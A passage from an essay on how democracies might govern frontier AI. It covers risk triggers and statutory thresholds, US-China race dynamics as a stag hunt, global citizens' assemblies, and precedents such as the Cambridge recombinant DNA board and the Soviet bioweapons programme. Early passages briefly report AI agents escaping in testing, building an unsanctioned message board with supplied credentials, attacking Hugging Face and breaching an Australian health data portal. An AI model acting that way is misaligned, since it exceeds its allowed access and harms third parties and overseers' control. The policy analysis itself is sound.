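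A very sensitive trigger creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year, one of which leads to a dangerous escape. The trigger catches that one, but it also goes off in one of every thousand harmless tests. It would stop work about eleven times a year, about ten of them false alarms. If each stop lasted three days, the false alarms would take up a month of testing, and staff would soon look for ways to switch the trigger off. How many false alarms to accept for each real warning is partly a question of values, so the public should help decide it in advance.

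Developers can also evade a threshold without breaking the law. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes twice that amount today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds in a year. A developer could then produce the same capability with about 0.67 × 10^26 operations, and the Act wouldn't apply. The summary says officials could raise the threshold by rule, but mentions no power to lower it.

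A rule's wording can also leave gaps. In May, the agents built their message board using login details that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A rule against "unauthorised access" might well not have covered that. Regulators can reduce evasion by using several triggers at once and revising them often, but someone has to do that work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many tasks the bill gives one new office, including reviewing incident reports, licensing verifiers and advising on emergency orders.

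Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. An essay in New Humanist warns that fear of AI could lead democracies to suspend freedoms and pass laws that are hard to undo, and notes that the EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm expiry date. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire, but the Secretary could renew a final order every 90 days without limit. Congress would be notified of each renewal but would not vote on it.

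American experience suggests that notices are a weak check. Under a 1976 law, both houses of Congress are supposed to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, yet the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Letting the Secretary renew a halt once and requiring Congress to approve any further extension would be safer. But if Congress were deadlocked, a dangerous project could then restart because the order had run out. To prevent that, the law could keep the order in force until an independent assessor confirmed that the original danger was gone, and let a court end it sooner if the government could no longer justify it.

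## How to decide together with other countries

American voters can limit the risk that OpenAI and Anthropic take, but not what developers in China do. AI can also harm people in other countries, who have no vote on the laws that govern its developer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

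A limit in one country may also achieve less than its voters expect. Suppose that American developers create 60% of the risk of catastrophe and Chinese developers create the other 40%. An American ban would still leave the Chinese 40%, and more if researchers and investors moved to China. But a ban could also reduce the Chinese risk, because developers who copy the leader have less to copy when the leader slows down. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so a government that wants to continue development can always argue that stopping alone would be pointless.

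### The race as a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that this problem is easier to solve than it looks. They describe a race between companies inside a race between countries. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win if America slowed down. If the countries stopped racing, the companies could no longer make that argument.

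Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Many people think of such races as a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he expects someone else to leave first. In the race for AI, the stag is development slow enough to make safe, which they call pacing, and the hare is a temporary lead.

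An example with invented numbers shows how much trust a country would need. The table gives one country's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth

3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

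Pacing is better than racing when 4p > p + 2, so *p* must be above two-thirds. A government that had no idea what its rival would do, and put *p* at one half, would race, because racing would be worth 2.5 and pacing 2. Two countries could therefore race even though both would prefer to slow down together.

Suppose that racing against a pacing rival pays 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every value of *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it because the country would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

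### Which game Washington and Beijing are in

Whether a government prefers racing to a shared slowdown depends partly on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose that a lead is worth 5 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe, and that a shared slowdown is safe and worth 4. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, racing ahead alone is worth 5(1 − *q*), which is less than 4 only when *q* is above 20%. A government that put the risk at 3% would still want to race. If it valued a safe lead at only 4.1, it would prefer the slowdown once the risk exceeded about 2.4%. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI, yet one could prefer to race and the other to slow down, because the first cares more about being ahead.

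A single government that would race no matter what the others did is enough to prevent a joint slowdown. If Washington would race whatever Beijing did, Beijing would do better to race as well, even if it would have preferred that both slow down.

President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). Someone who believes this values a lead very highly, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. But in November, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China's position has also shifted. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, its delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to four people who attended (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*,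 2026). In November 2026, President Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Statements like these are weak evidence, because a country that plans to race still gains if its rival slows down. In the stag hunt above, it gets 3 instead of 2, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends to do. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Proposing that both countries slow down and admit inspectors would be a better test. A government in a stag hunt would accept if it thought the inspections were good enough, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would refuse or hold out for inspections it could evade.

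Inspections could also turn the prisoner's dilemma above into a stag hunt. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat halfway through the period, and the other country then races too. If the gains build up evenly, the cheat gets the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5, and its rival gets the average of 0 and 2, or 1. Pacing is now worth 3*p* + 1 and racing 1.5*p* + 2, so pacing is better when *p* is above two-thirds, as in the original stag hunt. If inspectors took longer than two-thirds of the period to catch the cheat, cheating would again be worth more than the 4 that each country gets when both pace.

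Landemore and Tang may therefore be right about the remedy even if they are too optimistic about the payoffs. Speed is the greater difficulty, because if a lead of a few months gave one country a decisive military or economic advantage, its gains wouldn't build up evenly, and inspectors would have to catch that country within weeks.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, with few results. At the 2024 talks, the Chinese delegation quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on a capability. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

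According to Sullivan, the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries in the spring of 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue between their governments. The first session took place during trade talks in September, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

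Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed a human must always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

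Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. At a summit in Shenzhen that week, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The chip limits don't prove that Washington is in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that wanted a shared slowdown but doubted its rival would also try to hold the rival back.

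The incident channel is the most practical of these results. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States doesn't clearly meet the first condition. Even California's reporting law probably didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, so the US government might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone.

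The choice of threshold also affects which incidents qualify. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but possibly not Chan's.

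A working channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for a deliberate attack, which is a good reason to build it. But neither country would learn from it whether the other was pacing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of September's summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

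Citizens have had no part in any of this. An oral understanding between two presidents gives a legislature no text to approve or reject, and either president can later deny what it meant.

### A citizens' assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang think that ending a stag hunt takes assurance, which requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Part of the verification is under way, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators check. Landemore and Tang argue that such evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

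An assembly could give the evaluators a standard that no competitor wrote, which they lack. Its members would set a limit on risk, evaluators would find out what developers were doing, and the members would then say publicly whether each country had kept to the limit. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends a similar mandate for assemblies in general.

The members couldn't inspect a training run, so they would depend on evaluators with equal access in both countries. The pledges that Landemore and Tang cite come from two American companies. If Chinese developers made no such pledge, the assembly could assure Beijing that American companies were pacing, but it couldn't give Washington the same assurance about Chinese companies. In the stag hunt, that would raise China's estimate of *p* and leave America's unchanged.

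Choosing the members would be just as contentious. An assembly of 100 that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. This is fair if everyone who might die counts equally. But an American senator would ask why four Americans should speak for the country that builds most of the leading models, and four people are too few to represent American opinion. An assembly of 1,000 would have about 41 Americans. Organisers could also require a limit to win a majority of the Chinese members, of the American members and of the whole assembly. This would be unequal, because it would give a veto to only those two national groups, but neither government is likely to trust a limit that its own citizens had rejected.

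### Asking a billion people first

A global assembly takes years to organise. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a faster process for writing a "global constitution" for AI. It has three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models turn the answers into a draft within months.
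2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, debate the main issues. A global citizens' assembly, which the United Nations (UN) would convene, then confirms, changes or replaces the text.

If time runs out, the earlier drafts are still available. Landemore points to evidence that the first two stages are feasible. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, within a week. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality.

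Those examples are good evidence that companies can reach many people quickly, but not that the answers would represent humanity. With 81,000 answers, the margin of error is only about a third of a percentage point, but that covers only chance, not the bias from leaving out people who don't use Claude. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, about an eighth of the world's population. Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this.

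China's exclusion would be harder to correct. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so a consultation on their platforms would miss most people in the country America most needs to reassure. Landemore appeals to Chinese technology leaders to join, but they would have to ask their questions under state censorship.

The models could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, a long-running poll. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She suggests having several models debate the draft and record their disagreements, though a few companies would still control them all. In a later essay, she and Tang call for independence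 from those companies, which the first stage lacks.

Landemore compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. It is reasonable to hope that principles about what AI is for will gain influence the same way. But this gradual process doesn't suit the race between states, where a government needs to know within months whether its rival is cheating.

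### Precedents and the UN

The first global citizens' assembly met online in late 2021, around the time of the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups then found candidates near each place. The organisers picked 100 members from these candidates by a second lottery. The members wrote a declaration and presented it at the conference, but no government had promised to act on it. The assembly is good evidence that organisers can select ordinary people from around the world and have them agree on a text, but it offers little evidence that governments would listen to them.

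The European Union has gone further within its own borders. Its institutions have assembled about 2,000 randomly selected residents from across the EU in ten panels, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. These panels worked across many languages, but they had institutions that could act on their advice, and the world as a whole has no equivalent. The European Commission can propose a law for the whole EU, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can pass it.

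Campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, say the assembly planned to begin with climate and turn to AI in early 2026. Both help run the project, so they have an interest in its success. None of the supporters they name builds frontier AI.

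The Global Citizens' Assembly also supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give community assemblies and global deliberation a place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meeting was in Geneva in July 2026. The campaign launched a white paper that month and published recommendations for the next meeting. For now it has no formal power, and its influence depends on whether governments include it.

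One clear advantage of the UN is that every member state has an equal seat. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, value this but warn that the dialogue could become a symbolic event that governments attend and then ignore. They want a regular reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence, which the Citizens' Track would need. The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment of AI on 1 July, according to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Such a panel could give an assembly risk estimates that no single country had produced.

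### Enforcement, censorship and unequal voice

Nobody could force a country to obey a global assembly. Landemore expects states that refuse to take part to face penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable deals on chips. Those penalties could sway a country that buys its chips abroad, but they would have little effect on the United States, which controls much of the supply. China already faces American restrictions, and Bessent says that it has ordered few of the chips it can still buy because it is building its own. The penalties would therefore be weakest against the two countries that matter most. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes combining a Global AI Assembly with public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies. Owners can give a company orders, unlike an assembly that only issues declarations, but governments would first have to acquire the stakes.

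Another problem is that members from authoritarian states might not vote freely. A Chinese member might fear punishment at home for supporting a strict limit, or might support a loose one under instructions. Organisers could protect members to some extent by holding secret ballots and publishing the totals only for large regions, but they couldn't undo years of censorship in a few weeks of hearings. Leaving Chinese citizens out would still be worse, because the Chinese government would then have no reason to accept the assembly as a witness.

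Even a perfectly free assembly might put unequal pressure on the two sides. If it found that both countries were exceeding the limit, American politicians would have to answer to voters who had heard the finding, whereas Chinese leaders could suppress it. Public pressure might then slow only the democracies. This seems to me the most serious objection to the proposal. Equal inspections are the best answer, because they would let the United States restrain itself only if China does too.

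People in poorer countries would have an unequal voice too, even if the lottery were fair. Bąk and colleagues write that AI systems reach many countries in Asia and the Pacific before regulators there can evaluate them, and that the region has barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. A member from such a country would rely more on the briefings than a member whose newspapers had covered the subject for years, so whoever wrote the briefings would have more influence over that member.

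### Deciding locally

Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of the research centre GovLab, and Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argue for local decisions instead. A city can decide this year whether its schools use chatbots or its police use facial recognition, without waiting for the United States and China to trust each other. Residents can see whether the decision worked, and a bad rule does less damage in one city than it would everywhere. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that deliberation might slow decisions down just enough to make them legitimate and safer.

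For most uses of AI, this is a better approach than a global assembly, but a city that bans a dangerous model is no safer if a developer trains it elsewhere. Local votes can still affect the pace of AI development somewhat when many places vote the same way. Many American towns have rejected data centres, and Trump said in November that he would penalise companies that tried to build them abroad. If he did, and enough towns kept refusing, developers would have fewer places to build, though China's developers would be free to continue.

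Local assemblies could also contribute to a global decision. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a network in which partners hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the findings in a global report. Assemblies in a hundred cities could each hear the same estimates and name the highest chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity that they would accept. If the answers from Ohio, Nairobi and Chengdu were similar, negotiators would have a number to start from. If they were very different, negotiators would know that a single global limit would leave many people feeling that others had chosen it for them.

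## How democracies governed earlier dangerous technologies

Democracies have made decisions about nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, biological weapons, research on human embryos and experiments on dangerous pathogens, often while experts still disagreed about how great the danger was. In each case, it matters who decided, how much the public knew, how long the decision took, what it restricted, and whether the restriction held.

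### Nuclear weapons

President Roosevelt and a few advisers decided to build the atomic bomb, and American voters had no part in the decision. Congress approved about $2 billion, although only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. Harry Truman learned the details after he became president in April 1945, and the public found out when the United States bombed Hiroshima that August. The government had a good reason for secrecy at first, since Germany might have built a bomb too, but the project continued in secret after Germany surrendered in May.

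Congress took some control after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved bomb production from the army to a civilian commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. But the same law kept nearly all information about the weapons secret. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers recommended in a secret report against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead with it three months later.

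In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1959, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, radioactive deposits were found in wheat and milk in the northern United States, and protests grew as people learned of the danger. The American and Soviet governments had informally stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. On 5 August 1963, after more than eight years of talks, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

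Public pressure probably kept the test-ban talks alive, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 then gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to finish them. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* says that concern about fallout forced the governments to negotiate. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes historians who agree, but also cites the missile crisis, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made Kennedy much keener on arms control. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators worried about world opinion, but also about their allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of the bomb to other countries.

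The treaty dealt with the part of the danger that voters could see, but it allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963. A complete ban failed largely because the Americans and the Soviets couldn't agree on inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. The three signatories have kept to the ban on atmospheric tests, which other countries can detect from a distance. France and China didn't sign, and both tested in the atmosphere after 1963, China until 1980. The world's stock of nuclear weapons roughly doubled over the two decades after the treaty.

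Voters knew far less about the risk of an accident. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers reported the crash, but the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. In a 1969 government document, a weapons-safety engineer concluded that one simple switch had prevented a detonation. The journalist Eric Schlosser, author of *Command and Control*, made the document public in 2013. He also obtained a record of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. Americans voted in five presidential elections in those years without knowing about most of those accidents and incidents.

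Officials set an acceptable risk of accidental nuclear explosions without asking the people living near the bases whether they agreed. Schlosser describes a 1950s military study that put the tolerable chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in the United States at 1 in 100,000 a year. For the less powerful atomic bomb, the limit was 1 in 125 a year, or about a 15% chance over twenty years.

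### The scientists' pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and they usually copy the result inside bacteria. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning experiments that would have put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack called him to object, because escaped bacteria might spread a new disease. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

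*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how one scientist's caution led to a worldwide pause on some DNA experiments. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during much of the dispute. In 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about a much easier way to splice DNA, and participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. In July 1974 a small committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

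About 150 scientists from 13 countries then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Berg chose whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the danger of each, and NIH published guidelines based on their discussions in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest physical precautions, to P4, with the most.

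Impressively, competitive scientists stopped their own work before it had hurt anyone. But the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when they were safe enough. Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had sent the meeting an open letter demanding public participation. Baltimore was wrong that there was nobody else to turn to, as he and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discovered in their own city the following year.

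### The Cambridge review board

Early in 1976 Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements, but the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how the plan still became a public dispute. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe and invited a city councillor to an internal meeting. On 8 June a weekly newspaper, the Boston Phoenix, ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university.

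Vellucci held hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing audiences. He asked why scientists should do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. Scientists had until then treated the hazard as a matter for laboratories and national research policy, but Vellucci treated it as a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad powers. The council voted five to four, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, to ask for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories. It extended the halt twice, by three months and then by 30 days, while the new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board studied the question.

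James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board's members and explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people wanted supporters and opponents of the research on the board, along with a few neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists, but the city had a problem because biologists disagreed, and he doubted he could find any without a fixed view. He therefore appointed residents from different walks of life and told them to consider only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge.

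The board had eight voting members, four women and four men, after the city's health commissioner gave up his vote to avoid a conflict of interest. They included a nurse, a hospital's board secretary, a structural engineer, a physician and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board. They could hire consultants and demand documents from both universities. They heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. A weekend assembly gets far less time. Members cross-examined the witnesses, who ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians.

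Board member Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic, described the board's view of the evidence in a note printed with Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*. The board noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and theory, with little data. Some members also doubted that bacteria that were safe in ideal tests would be safe in a busy laboratory. These are sensible doubts that people without a biology degree can raise.

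In its report the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH required. On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and then adopted nearly all of the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. The main conditions appear in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977):

- Experiments in P3 laboratories had to use a weakened strain of bacteria certified at a level called EK2. NIH's test for EK2 was that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could keep the inserted DNA alive outside the laboratory.
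- Nobody could do experiments that needed more protection than P3 and EK2 together.
- Universities had to train all laboratory staff and write a manual of procedures for the city to review.
- They had to check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each university's safety committee had to include someone from the community with no ties to the institution.
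- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The EK2 rule shows how lay members can go beyond expert advice without ignoring it. According to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes said the board feared that NIH would later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, so it added a precaution that would burden researchers little. The board took the idea from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule was stricter than necessary but praised the board's work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, also praised the board's work.

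Some scientists were less content. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade experiments NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert of Harvard did some of his most important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. A city's rules can't stop research from moving elsewhere. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the recommendations through, gave this as a reason for allowing the work. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, she said that if scientists couldn't do it in their laboratories, they would do it in their basements in the next town.

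In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the rules when it passed another ordinance, and by 1979 the city's safety committee had too few members to function. Biogen, a biotechnology company, discovered the mistake in 1980 while looking for a site, and it helped the city revive the rules. NIH's guidelines didn't bind companies, because they took no NIH grants. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it resisted a full annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions on a building that the city might then close. In 1981 the council voted eight to one for a revised ordinance that required an annual inspection instead of the review. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but it gave up after meeting strong opposition and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

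Scheffler argues from this history that strict but predictable local rules helped the industry grow. The area around Boston now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and 90 of its communities had passed their own rules by 2024. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so the rules may deserve only a little credit. But they clearly didn't drive the industry away, though many scientists had feared they would.

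The Cambridge case is the best evidence here that ordinary people can understand a technical dispute and set conditions that researchers can work under, but it is much weaker evidence that they can prevent a disaster. Recombinant DNA turned out to be far less dangerous than people feared, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, so the board would have looked equally wise if it had added no conditions. The board started from the standard that the research be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt", which no witness could literally have met. In practice the members must have accepted some small risk, but they never stated how much.

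Park and Thacher, who wanted more public control of science, doubted that other cities could easily repeat the experience. It depended on a city manager who chose independent-minded people, and on respected local scientists willing to contradict Harvard. The board did not consider what genetic engineering should be used for, because its mandate covered only safety. But it said that knowledge can't justify a risk to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

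### Biological weapons

Meselson had already helped to end the much more dangerous US biological weapons programme. He had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague of Meselson's, consulted him. On 25 November that year Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons. He added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years but continued defensive research, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

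Scientists and protesters influenced this decision, but Nixon made it with the National Security Council, and neither Congress nor the voters had to approve it. The council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary. The United States gave up little because it already had nuclear weapons.

An international ban soon followed, when governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It took effect in March 1975. Britain's original draft provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg (2014) notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

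At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that together could begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The programme stayed secret until October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing, when the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain. According to Zilinskas, many people outside the security services first heard of it in 1994, when a British newspaper identified the defector.

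Even people inside the programme knew little about who had ordered it. According to a National Defense University paper, managers in its civilian branch weren't cleared to learn of high-level decisions. Mikhail Gorbachev knew the programme existed, though the military habitually lied to him and the rest of the leadership. He denied its existence to Western leaders, who raised it with him or his government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories, but the talks on how to do so collapsed in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

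Secrecy caused trouble on the American side too. Leitenberg describes how, after Nixon's decision in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons. The National Security Council didn't learn of the deception until early 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that it hadn't influenced their leaders, but it could easily have undone the trust that Nixon's decision was meant to create.

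The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong warning for any agreement to slow AI down. The treaty banning such weapons had no inspections, so it restrained only the countries that meant to obey it. The United States could tolerate this because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack and Soviet biological weapons couldn't reach the American mainland outside Alaska. A country that kept to an AI agreement while a rival secretly raced ahead might suffer much more harm.

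### Embryo research and the 14-day limit

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. The technique also let scientists study human embryos in a dish. Some people thought this research was close to killing, while others thought it would help infertile couples. In 1982 the British government asked a committee led by the moral philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its 16 members came from medicine, science, law, social work and other fields.

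The Warnock committee recommended in 1984 that research on human embryos be legal until 14 days after fertilisation and a crime after that. At about 15 days the first trace of the body's main axis appears, and after this stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, so it can begin to be considered a single individual. The committee didn't claim that an embryo's moral worth changes on that day. Mary Warnock, its chair, valued a fixed number of days because anyone could count them, whereas a rule based on when an embryo becomes a person would have restarted the argument in every case. Three members still opposed all research on embryos.

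Parliament took another six years to legislate. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used up the time and it failed. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme, and scientists spent the next few years explaining their work to members. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the limit law and set up an authority to license each project.

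An early vote would therefore have produced a ban, and a later one produced a limit that has lasted for more than 35 years. Supporters of the research can argue that members became better informed, while opponents can reply that one side used the delay to lobby. Both are probably right, and it is hard to say which vote better represented the public.

The 14-day limit was also easy to obey, because for a quarter of a century the law forbade something nobody could do. Scientists first reported growing human embryos for as long as 12 or 13 days in 2016. Once they could reach the limit, pressure to relax it grew. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped the limit from its list of prohibited work, and Britain's regulator has since recommended extending it to 28 days. A limit on AI risk would face this pressure from the start if developers were already close to it.

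### Experiments on dangerous pathogens

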